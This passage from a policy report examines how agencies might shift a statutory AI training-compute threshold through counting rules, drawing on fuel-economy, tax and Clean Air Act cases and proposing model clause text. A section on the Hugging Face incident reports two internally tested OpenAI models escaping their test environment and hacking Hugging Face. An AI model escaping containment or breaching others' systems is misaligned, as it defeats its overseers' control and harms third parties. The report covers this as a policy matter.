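Other laws have had this problem for decades. In 1975 Congress told carmakers to double the average fuel economy of new cars within ten years, to 27.5 miles per gallon. It left the testing to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but required EPA to keep the test procedures of model year 1975 or use others that gave comparable results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which administers the standards, called this in 1989 the "measuring stick" that came with the goal.

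NHTSA now sets the yearly fuel economy standards, so the numbers are no longer entirely fixed in statute. But Congress still sets the threshold for the "gas guzzler" tax, which applies to cars below 22.5 miles per gallon and relies on the same EPA tests.

EPA changed its tests after 1975, and in 1979 two manufacturers complained that some of the changes lowered their cars' measured fuel economy. After a court ordered it to write a rule, EPA raised the manufacturers' past averages in 1985 to compensate, but it refused to lower them for a change that had raised measured fuel economy. Test cars in 1975 had typically driven about 4,000 miles, but from 1976 EPA accepted cars with up to 10,000, and a car uses less fuel once its engine has been run in. Nobody disputed that correcting in both directions would have cancelled most or all of the manufacturers' gains.

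Consumer groups sued, and in *Center for Auto Safety v. Thomas* (1987), three D.C. Circuit judges agreed with them about the extra mileage, which had improved only the test result. In their view, if EPA corrected past results to keep them comparable, it also had to correct results that were too high. They required no correction for a new way of setting the test equipment, which had also raised some scores, because it did so by giving credit for cars with less air resistance, and those cars do use less fuel on the road.

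The full D.C. Circuit vacated the panel's ruling, reinstated it in May 1988, and withdrew it for good that September in *Center for Auto Safety v. Thomas* (1988). The judges had split evenly on whether the consumer groups had standing, meaning a concrete enough injury to bring the case, so the court had no power to rule on the merits. EPA's one-sided correction stayed in force. A drafter can use the panel's distinction between a real improvement and an artefact of the test, but can't cite it as law.

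The GAO, Congress's auditor, had objected to another part of the 1985 rule, in which EPA planned to make some later test changes through informal circulars and compensate manufacturers afterwards if a change hurt them. The GAO concluded that the circulars would violate the statute, and that compensating manufacturers would not make up for the public's lost chance to take part in the decision.

### A dispute over half a percent

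The requirement of comparable results still matters. In 2014 EPA announced a new test fuel containing 10% ethanol. It holds less energy per gallon than the old ethanol-free fuel, so the same car travels fewer miles per gallon, and EPA needed a factor to correct for the difference. A factor of 1 means that a car's fuel economy changes by the same percentage as the fuel's energy content. In 2024 EPA chose 0.81. Ethanol and fuel producers argued that the factor for modern engines was close to 1, and that EPA's correction was therefore too small and would make every car score too low.

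In *Texas Corn Producers v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the Fifth Circuit put the difference at about 0.52% of the standards' stringency. On the producers' view, even that small difference meant that a car that should have measured 22.55 miles per gallon would have measured about 22.43, and its manufacturer would have owed at least $1,000 in tax. The court said the comparability requirement prevents EPA from changing the standards, or Congress's tax, "through a backdoor".

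EPA lost because of how it chose the factor. It tested 11 cars, from model years 2013 to 2016, and used the results from ten, although its earlier guidance called for 75 to 100. The factors for the ten cars ranged from 0.44 to 1.05. One commenter calculated that the data could show only that the average for all cars was between 0.42 and 1.20. Excluding one disputed car and restoring another would have raised EPA's figure from 0.81 to 0.90. EPA answered the extensive criticism in two paragraphs, and the court set aside both the factor and the change of fuel.

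An agency that recalculates compute counts for a sample of models will face the same questions about its sample.

### The electric-car multiplier

An electric car burns no petrol, so the Department of Energy sets a conversion factor in watt-hours per gallon. Dividing this factor by the car's electricity use gives its rating in miles per gallon. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) works through a car that uses 265 watt-hours per mile in the city and 220 on the highway, which averages to 244.75 under the official weighting. Its rating depends heavily on which version of the factor applies:

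| Version of the factor | Watt-hours per gallon | Car's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 rule without its multiplier | 12,307 | 50 mpg |
| 2000 rule as issued | 82,049 | 335 mpg |
| 2023 proposal | 23,160 | 95 mpg |
| 2024 rule, for 2030 and later | 28,996 | 118 mpg |

Most of the 335 comes from a multiplier of 1/0.15, or about 6.7. The department took this multiplier in 2000 from a neighbouring provision on alternative fuels, which expressly excludes electric cars, and said its purpose was to reward electric cars' benefits to the nation. In 2023 the department proposed dropping the multiplier, but in 2024 it decided to phase it out by 2030 instead, partly to encourage manufacturers to build more electric cars in the meantime.

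In *State of Iowa v. Wright* (2025), the Eighth Circuit accepted that the Department of Energy had some discretion in applying the factors Congress had listed, such as the efficiency of electricity generation and the relative scarcity of fuels. But it held that this discretion did not include inflating fuel-economy ratings to promote electric cars. A compute agency that counted operations at half weight for open models, or for models made by small firms, would invite the same objection, because its rule would no longer be a measurement.

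The court also rejected a change that it considered lawful in substance, because the public had not had a fair chance to comment on it. The department had proposed averaging the mix of power stations expected over five model years. It then adopted a method that followed the cars' use over 40 years, though the proposal contained almost no hint of this.

When the court set aside the 2024 rule, the phase-out disappeared and the 2000 rule came back with its multiplier intact. E&E News' *Court tosses out Biden-era fuel economy formula for electric vehicles* calls this a "strange effect". The department restored the figure of 82,049 in January 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Iowa Challenges Amended Electric Vehicle Fuel Economy Rule* (2026) reports that Iowa sued again the next month.

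The model clause has a gap because subsection (f) supplies a default count only when no rule is in force. If a court struck down an amended counting rule, the previous rule would normally return, even if it had the same defect, and the default would not apply.

### The $1 billion minimum tax

The fuel-economy statute tied the measure to a baseline, but the corporate alternative minimum tax, which Congress created in 2022, gives its agency, the Treasury, much more freedom. Corporations whose annual income averages more than $1 billion over three years must pay at least 15% of that income in tax. Income here means "adjusted financial statement income", which starts from the profit a company reports to investors. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Navigating Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* notes that the statute lets the Treasury adjust it further.

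The Treasury has changed the tax's reach in two ways without changing the $1 billion threshold. One is a safe harbour that spares companies the full calculation if a simpler measure of their income is below a set limit. In June 2025 the Treasury raised that limit from $500 million to $800 million, which EY's *US Treasury Department and IRS issue new CAMT interim guidance* (2025) says may make it easier for a corporation to stay out of the tax.

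The limit for the simpler calculation is below $1 billion because that calculation leaves out many adjustments and can give too low a figure. With a limit of $500 million, a company would wrongly fall below the $1 billion threshold only if its full figure were at least twice the simple one, whereas with a limit of $800 million, a full figure 25% higher could be enough.

The other way is to change the income measure. In February 2026 the Treasury issued Notice 2026-7, its fifth since it first proposed regulations in 2024. The notice adds adjustments for repairs, domestic research and several other costs, according to EY's *Additional interim CAMT guidance allows new AFSI adjustments* (2026). Suppose such adjustments take $150 million a year off the income of a company that averages $1.1 billion. Its average falls to $950 million, and the tax no longer applies to it, although its business hasn't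 changed.

Some of these adjustments may well be right, since a measure based on the accounts companies prepare for investors can penalise investment. Critics in Congress see them as a tax cut, and Capitol Releases' *Warren, King, Lawmakers Slam Treasury for Creating Loopholes* reports their complaint that earlier notices weaken the tax "under the cover of bureaucratic rulemaking". Bloomberg Law's *Treasury Plans More Preliminary Guidance on Book-Income Tax* (2026) reports that the Treasury hopes to finalise the regulations in 2027, five years after Congress passed the tax. Until then, companies rely largely on notices.

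The same thing could happen with compute. The section on estimating the count suggested accepting rough estimates from developers below 7.7 × 10^25 operations. Like the Treasury's safe harbour, this is a convenience, and a later agency could raise the cut-off to 9.5 × 10^25 to please developers. The statute should therefore say that a rough estimate never excuses a developer whose full count is above 10^26.

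### When a wider count breaks the number

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (*UARG*, 2014), EPA had tried to change the statutory threshold itself. The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. Those figures suit ordinary pollutants, but they were far too low for greenhouse gases, which EPA decided to count as well, because even modest buildings with boilers can emit that much carbon dioxide. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* says that counting greenhouse gases would have brought in thousands of additional sources, many of them small ones that Congress never meant to regulate.

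EPA tried to solve this by setting a separate threshold of 100,000 tons for greenhouse gases, 400 to 1,000 times the statutory figures. The Court held, five to four on this issue, that EPA could not rewrite numbers Congress had stated plainly. It also rejected the wider count, partly because that count was workable only if EPA rewrote the numbers.

Counting a teacher model's training would put a compute agency in the same position. The agency would soon want to exempt small student models, say those below 10^25 operations, and *UARG* would strongly support the argument that it had no power to create this second threshold. Subsection (h) of the model clause avoids the problem by having the legislature set the minimum size.

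*UARG* protects a figure written in a statute well, but it does little to stop an agency from changing how the quantity is measured. In the fuel-economy cases, judges could compare EPA's factor with the 1975 tests, and the electric-car multiplier with a list of permitted considerations. In a case about the minimum tax, they would have much less to compare the agency's rules with. A compute statute therefore needs to include a standard that judges can use to check the agency's counting rules.

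### A reference set of models

The most direct way to keep counting rules from moving the threshold is a neutrality clause, which would require any new rule to give roughly the same counts as before for a fixed set of existing models, just as EPA's tests have to match those of 1975.

The five models in the earlier table on active parameters can serve as a small trial set. If the agency switched from active to total parameters, Llama 3.1 405B's count would stay the same because it uses all its parameters, but the other four models' counts would rise by factors of 10 to 33. A neutrality clause would therefore block this switch, which multiplies the example project's count by 15. It would probably also block weighting by bits, which would roughly halve the count of any model trained mainly in 8-bit arithmetic. It should allow a more careful version of the formula 6ND, which adds about 6% to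 Llama's total.

If the clause allowed no tolerance, every small correction could lead to a lawsuit, as happened with the test fuel. A limit of 10% on the median would be reasonable, because the largest training runs grow that much in less than a month at the growth rate used throughout this report.

The comparison should always be with the original counts, not with those under the latest rule. Otherwise the agency could almost double the total through seven increases of 10%, each within the limit. The original counts also need a fixed basis, or the agency could start with an extreme rule and keep to it. The default in subsection (f) can provide that basis, since it covers the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

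EPA's eleven cars show why the size and choice of the set matter. Very few models are above 10^26, so the set should include models well below that level. Epoch AI counted 33 public models above 10^25, so a set of about 30 seems possible. A body other than the enforcing agency should compile the set by a mechanical rule, such as taking the largest models released in the three years before the law. Many developers of these models have published very little, so that body would need the power to ask for figures in confidence.

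Old records will be incomplete, but this matters less than it would for compliance because the test compares two counts of the same model, and many errors change both by the same proportion. If a developer overstates its training tokens by 30%, both counts of pre-training rise by 30%, so their ratio stays the same. Errors in the split between stages cancel less completely, so the compiler should put most of its effort into getting that split right.

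Testing a counting rule on a reference set can miss its effect on kinds of models that are rare or absent in the set. If only two of the 30 reference models had learned from a large teacher model, counting the teacher's training would barely move the median, but it would add 3 × 10^26 operations to the example project's total. A second limit, on how many individual models' counts may change sharply, helps only once learning from a teacher is common in the set.

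### Questions to reserve for the legislature

It is safer to settle the most important choices in the statute. Two short provisions would remove nearly all the range in the project's table. One would limit the rule to operations that a computer performs, each counted once whatever its precision, which rules out using total parameters or weighting by bits. The other would exclude the operations used to train a general teacher model.

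With both provisions in place, the project's count can range only from 2.4 × 10^25, if the agency ignores the teacher's forward passes, to 1.04 × 10^26, if it counts them all. The highest possible count is then a little over four times the lowest, down from 55 times. The threshold still falls within that range, so the legislature might also specify how to count forward passes. But each rule it adds to the statute is harder to change later. The two provisions deal with the largest numbers, and the agency can handle the rest.

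The statute should also separate reasons for changing how operations are counted from reasons for changing the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest aiming a threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 because the present one covers more models than a regulator can usefully evaluate. That may be sensible advice for whoever sets the threshold, but an agency that only decides how to count has no authority to follow it by adjusting its counting rule until 15 models are left above the threshold.

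### Limits on direction and size

Limits on the agency's changes to the count should apply both to adding operations and to removing them. If a legislature worried about weak enforcement let the agency only add operations, the agency could still raise the example project's count from 2.4 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^26, and it couldn't correct a rule that counted too much. A legislature worried about overreach might allow only removals, but then the agency couldn't respond when developers moved their work into a stage outside the count. EPA's 1985 correction, which ran only in the manufacturers' favour, is another good reason to limit changes in both directions.

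A limit on size is more useful, but it shouldn't be a fixed cap on how much any current model's count may change. If the cap were 25% a year, the agency would need almost seven years to phase in the teacher's forward passes for the example project. By then, developers would probably be using another method.

Large changes could instead go to the legislature before they take effect. For instance, if a new rule would change the number of current models above the threshold by more than a fifth, it could take effect only after Congress had been in session for 60 days. Congress can already reject a federal rule by joint resolution, though the president can veto the resolution. The delay would make it harder for an agency to present a large change as a technical one.

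### Lead time and past training

The fuel-economy statute required EPA to issue changes to its tests at least 12 months before the model year in which they applied. That much notice suits cars, which take years to design. But 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top 8-bit speed would finish the example project's training in about 35 days, so with a year's notice the developer could train ten such models under the old rule. The 90 days' notice in subsection (e) is closer to the right length.

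Subsection (e) protects training that has already begun, but it doesn't cover a developer's return to an old model. Suppose the agency starts counting forward passes after the example project is finished, and the developer then adds 10^24 operations of fine-tuning. Recounting everything gives 1.05 × 10^26, so a small update would bring the whole model under the law. Keeping the old count for the old work gives 2.5 × 10^25, but the developer could then build on the same base for years without ever counting the teacher's contribution.

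A fair compromise is to keep the old count for a model until someone adds more than 10^25 operations, the figure that subsection (g) already uses for a substantial modification. After that, the new rule would apply to the model's full history. The old count should also stay in place when the agency adopts a narrower one, so that a developer couldn't use the change to escape existing duties.

### Publishing the recalculation

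With every proposal, the agency should publish a table like the one at the start of this section, covering the reference set and recent models. It should include a table for each option it is considering, because the Eighth Circuit faulted the Department of Energy for adopting a method that its proposal had not described. For the example project, such a table would make a 15-fold increase obvious, even if the rule's wording were highly technical.

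The underlying data matter as much as the summary. EPA did not present a separate factor for each of its test cars. Commenters calculated those factors from its data, and the wide spread among them became central to the case against the rule. A compute agency can't publish everything, because token counts and model sizes are often trade secrets. But it can publish the ratio of the new count to the old for each model without naming the model, and report how many models would rise above the threshold and how many would fall below it.

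Publication doesn't stop a bad rule. It gives developers, researchers and legislators the evidence to oppose one while the agency can still change it.

### Who can challenge a count

A developer newly covered by a wider count can easily show an injury. If the agency used total parameters and put the example project at 3.6 × 10^26, its developer could point to its compliance costs and, with the reserved provisions in place, would have a strong case. A narrower count is harder to challenge. If the agency weighted operations by bits and put the project at 1.2 × 10^25, the developer would have no reason to sue, and a group worried about AI risks might have no more right to sue than the consumer groups did in 1988.

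The 2025 cases are more encouraging. The Fifth Circuit accepted that fuel producers would lose some sales, and the Eighth Circuit accepted that states would pay more to repair roads because electric cars are heavier. Both courts relied on financial or property injuries that judges easily recognise. The harm from an AI model that falls outside a reporting duty is less direct, and a competitor that still has to comply may be best placed to sue.

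A statute can let any adversely affected person bring a case, as the fuel-economy law does, but Congress can't remove the constitutional requirement that the person show an injury. The statute can also have an independent auditor check each new rule against the reference set and report publicly. An auditor can object without anyone having standing, as the GAO did in 1985.

Courts are also slow compared with AI development. The Eighth Circuit decided the case 17 months after the Department of Energy issued its rule. In that time the largest training runs would grow about sevenfold at the earlier rate. The neutrality test should therefore apply before a rule takes effect, with judges as a backstop.

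### Text for the model clause

Subsection (d) forbids the agency to change the number "through the rule" but doesn't say how to tell when it has done so. These additions would supply a test:

> (k) The rule may include only operations that a computer performs, and shall count each as one, whatever its numerical precision. It may not include the training of another model whose outputs the model learned from, unless the two models share a base.
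>
> (l) The National Institute of Standards and Technology shall list the 30 foundation models with the highest training compute among those released in the three years before this section took effect, and count each under subsection (f). A rule may not change the median of those counts by more than one-tenth, or change more than three of them by more than one-third.
>
> (m) With each proposed rule, the Agency shall publish how every option it is considering would affect the models listed under subsection (l) and models released in the past year. The Comptroller General shall report on whether the proposal complies with subsection (l).
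>
> (n) A new rule does not change the count for earlier training until further training of the model exceeds 10^25 operations. If a court sets aside a rule and the previous rule has the same defect, subsection (f) applies.

The Comptroller General heads the GAO. The allowance for three models in (l) accommodates a method that was rare when Congress passed the law, so one unusual project can't block a sensible change. A model like DeepSeek-R1 stays within the one-third limit, since its count rises by 25% if a rule adds its later training stages to its pre-training. The limit still catches weighting by bits, as long as at least four of the 30 models were trained mainly in 8-bit arithmetic.

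### Does neutrality remove the flexibility?

The obvious objection is that the agency received this power to respond to new training methods, and a response that changes nobody's count is pointless. The history of fuel-economy testing partly supports this objection. When the Fifth Circuit set aside EPA's factor, it left fuel-economy tests using ethanol-free fuel 11 years after EPA had announced the replacement. A compute law that took that long to account for reinforcement learning would have failed at its main task.

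Whether the objection holds depends on which models the clause protects. It would hold if every current model had to keep its count. Protecting only a fixed set of older models leaves much more room to change the counting rules, because a method those models barely used can be added to the count without changing their totals.

Suppose a law from 2024 had counted only pre-training, and the agency now wants to add all later stages. Llama 3.1 405B's count would rise by about 1%, and the counts of most models from that period would probably change by similar amounts, so the rule would pass. The count would double for a new model that uses half its operations for reinforcement learning. The clause allows this because the agency is only responding to developers who have moved work into a new stage. It would still stop the agency from doubling the counts of the older models, which have not changed.

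Some legitimate changes would fail. For example, if a stage left out of the default already made up 15% of the operations for the models in the set, counting it would raise their totals by about 18%, and the agency would have to ask Congress. The default should therefore name every stage that is common when the law passes, as the state laws do with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The set also constrains the agency less as it ages. After ten years, most of the computation behind a new model might come from methods that none of the 30 used, and the agency could then count almost all of it as it liked, within the limits in (c) and (k). Congress would need to update the set every few years. It shouldn't leave this to the agency, because every change the agency had already made would then become part of the next baseline.

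## What a counting rule cannot correct

If a developer leaves 2.25 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning out of its total, a good counting rule corrects the measurement error. But suppose a developer counts every operation, gets 4 × 10^25, and has a model as capable as those that took 10^26 a year earlier. The count is right, but the number in the statute no longer identifies the models the legislature had in mind, and changing which operations are included cannot fix that.

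### Anthropic's disclosure

As noted in the first section, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan and McCandlish added that many took considerably fewer, and that some of those advanced the frontier of capability. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, and that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high.

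机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, also reports Kaplan's forecast that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

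The figure includes reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from McCandlish that the figure covers post-training. So Anthropic didn't get under 10^26 by counting only pre-training.

However, Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a counting method, and a reply to the post describes the unit as "FLOPs of undeterminate nature". If Anthropic counted each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit operation, for example, a model that took 1.8 × 10^26 operations, all of them 8-bit, would be reported at 9 × 10^25. It is also unclear whether the figure includes a teacher model's forward passes. A common counting rule would settle both points and might move a few models over the threshold. It probably wouldn't move a model at 3 × 10^25, because the count would have to more than triple.

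Anthropic may still be covered by the state laws despite the disclosure. "Most" leaves room for some models above 10^26, and the same reply suggests that the largest Claude models may be among them. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer in California. But the duties for each frontier model, such as the transparency report before release, don't apply to its models below the threshold. A competitor with equally efficient methods and no model above 10^26 would have no duties at all.

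### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish reportedly also said that the 10^26 line had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident, although California's law didn't require it to.

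Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This threshold may concern the type of incident rather than compute, because the Act requires developers to report only certain kinds, mainly those involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's own request to California also suggests that the problem was something other than the compute threshold. Constantin reports that the company wants SB 53 to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Lowering the threshold would not extend the law to either. If the two models were also below 10^26 operations, the threshold was a further gap, but the incident is weak evidence for changing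 the number.

### What sixfold efficiency gains do to a fixed number

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs roughly a sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. A single benchmark can't measure this over long periods because models reach the top scores too quickly. The study therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, with a capability score for each model and a difficulty score for each test. This lets it compare models that never took the same tests.

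At that rate, a developer can match what 10^26 operations bought in one year with

10^26 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations

the next. The slower rate from the first section, a doubling every nine months, is about 2.5-fold a year. The gap between the two estimates grows quickly:

| Years later | Compute for the same capability, at sixfold a year | At a doubling every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
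| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. A tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress at the faster rate and 30 months at the slower one. More than three years have passed since Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure, so even 10^25 would not restore the original level of capability.

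How the threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. A legislature has to keep lowering it to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, but has to raise it as the largest training runs grow to cover only the leading models. After one year, the threshold would be 1.7 × 10^25 operations under the first aim and, if the largest runs grow fourfold a year, 4 × 10^26 under the second, about 24 times as high.

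California has formally chosen the second aim. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates so that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Anthropic's disclosure complicates this, because some of the most capable models are no longer among those built with the most compute.

### Adding the compute used after release

An agency can't change the threshold, but it will take much of the blame if the law misses an important model. Its counting rule is the most readily available tool it has, and it will get many suggestions for how to use it. Lawfare, for instance, argues that California may need to include a teacher model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is a frontier model. Another possible suggestion is to count deployment compute, the operations a model performs when people use it.

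The case for counting deployment compute starts from the fact that this compute affects what a model can do. Epoch AI points out that a model's abilities in use depend on its tools and on how much computation it gets for each task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that raising the compute limit in tests of AI agents changes their measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move.

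But adding deployment compute to the training total wouldn't capture that effect. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters that spends 10 million tokens on one very hard task. At 2N operations per token, the task takes

2 × (10^11) × (10^7) = 2 × 10^18 operations

which is one fifty-millionth of 10^26. The extra thinking that makes the model more capable barely registers. Now suppose that its customers together use 10 trillion tokens a day. That is 2 × 10^24 operations a day, and the model passes 10^26 in 50 days even if its training counts for nothing.

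The total would therefore mostly measure popularity. Two identical models could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one had more customers, and neither developer could know the result before training. The law would also cover many more models than a training threshold of 10^26 does. That may be a reasonable policy, but legislators would need to set a separate threshold for it and vote on it separately.

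### Converting to effective compute

Effective compute, a more sophisticated proposal, multiplies the operations a developer performed by a factor that reflects how much better its methods are than those of a reference year. With a factor of six, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have an effective total of 1.8 × 10^26, and the law would cover it.

If the agency counted each operation as six, the first section's formula, *T*/*s*, would give an effective threshold of 10^26 / 6, or about 1.7 × 10^25 real operations. The statute would still contain the figure 10^26, but the agency would have moved the threshold most of the way to Anthropic's proposal without asking the legislature.

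The agency would also have a wide choice of factors. With the slower estimate of 2.5, the same model's effective total is 7.5 × 10^25 and the law doesn't apply. No single factor is correct, because many improvements help more in larger training runs (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A factor measured in small experiments could therefore be badly wrong for the models the law is about.

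A variant of the counting rule would give extra weight to the most productive stage of training. Epoch AI reports that reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. An operation in that stage plainly improved the model more than another operation of pre-training would have. But the improvement depended on the base model, so a weight that fitted R1-Zero would probably not fit the next model.

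Researchers can use effective compute to compare models, since they can publish a range and revise it. It does not qualify as a counting rule under subsection (k), which requires each operation to count as one.

### The pressure to cover fewer models

An agency could also face pressure in the opposite direction, as more developers reach 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26 in April 2025. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% interval 45 to 148). It also projects that more models will be added each year than the year before.

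To get these figures, they project that AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They divide that training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Anthropic's disclosure gives some reason to think the forecast for 10^26 is too high, because developers may now be putting a smaller share of their compute into single large runs than that pattern implies. The forecast for smaller models could be too low, since the database includes only notable models.

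Epoch AI concludes from a separate projection that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes SB 53's yearly review as a response to the same "scope creep". An understaffed agency might be tempted to lighten its workload by changing the counting rule, for example by no longer counting rollouts.

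There is a good case for keeping the number high and stable, because developers can plan around it and small projects fall below it. A number lowered at the sixfold rate to track capability would be 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. At the earlier estimate of $7 million per 10^25 operations, that much compute costs about $320,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also favours a narrow law, but argues that the law's value depends on the state continuing to update its definition of "frontier".

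A revenue test can protect small projects, but it doesn't help with planning. A company can't easily prepare for a number that falls by five-sixths every year.

### Other ways to keep the law on target

The simplest remedy is a date on which the legislature must look at the number again. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, according to the California Assembly analysis, but legislators replaced that power with the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. A similar duty would give a federal agency somewhere to take its concerns other than the counting rule:

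> (o) Each year the Agency shall report to Congress how many models exceed the number in subsection (a), whether any of the most capable models do not exceed it, and whether Congress should change the number.

Congress can ignore the report, which is a weakness. A legislature could instead write a formula into the statute, such as a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning find that this threshold would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. But developers would have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret, and one enormous run could release many other companies from their duties at once. The formula would also miss efficient frontier models like Anthropic's if a rival's run were more than ten times as large.

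Capability tests address efficiency directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote to guide the state's legislation, proposes several factors that the law firm Farella Braun + Martel summarises as a model's emergent capabilities, the access it provides, where people deploy it and how it behaves in adversarial tests. Under this approach, a small model that helps design malware would attract scrutiny, while a larger one for business analytics might not.

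OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a model's prediction error before reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports a counterexample from Kaplan in which a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker of two OpenAI models first. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149).

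Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. These are closer than a compute count to what legislators care about, but they are taken after training. AISI's results also mean that a test has to specify how much compute the model may use, so a capability threshold needs its own counting rule.

The remaining option is to regulate developers. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists company valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue and staff numbers alongside training compute. California's November 2026 recommendations go further, with baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

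A trigger based on the developer fits Kaplan's point that compute still matters for research even when single training runs are small. A company that trains every model with 5 × 10^25 operations may use many times that on experiments, and its total budget would still identify it as a leading developer. But such a trigger also covers a large company's harmless models, and it misses a small company that builds a very capable model on a small budget.
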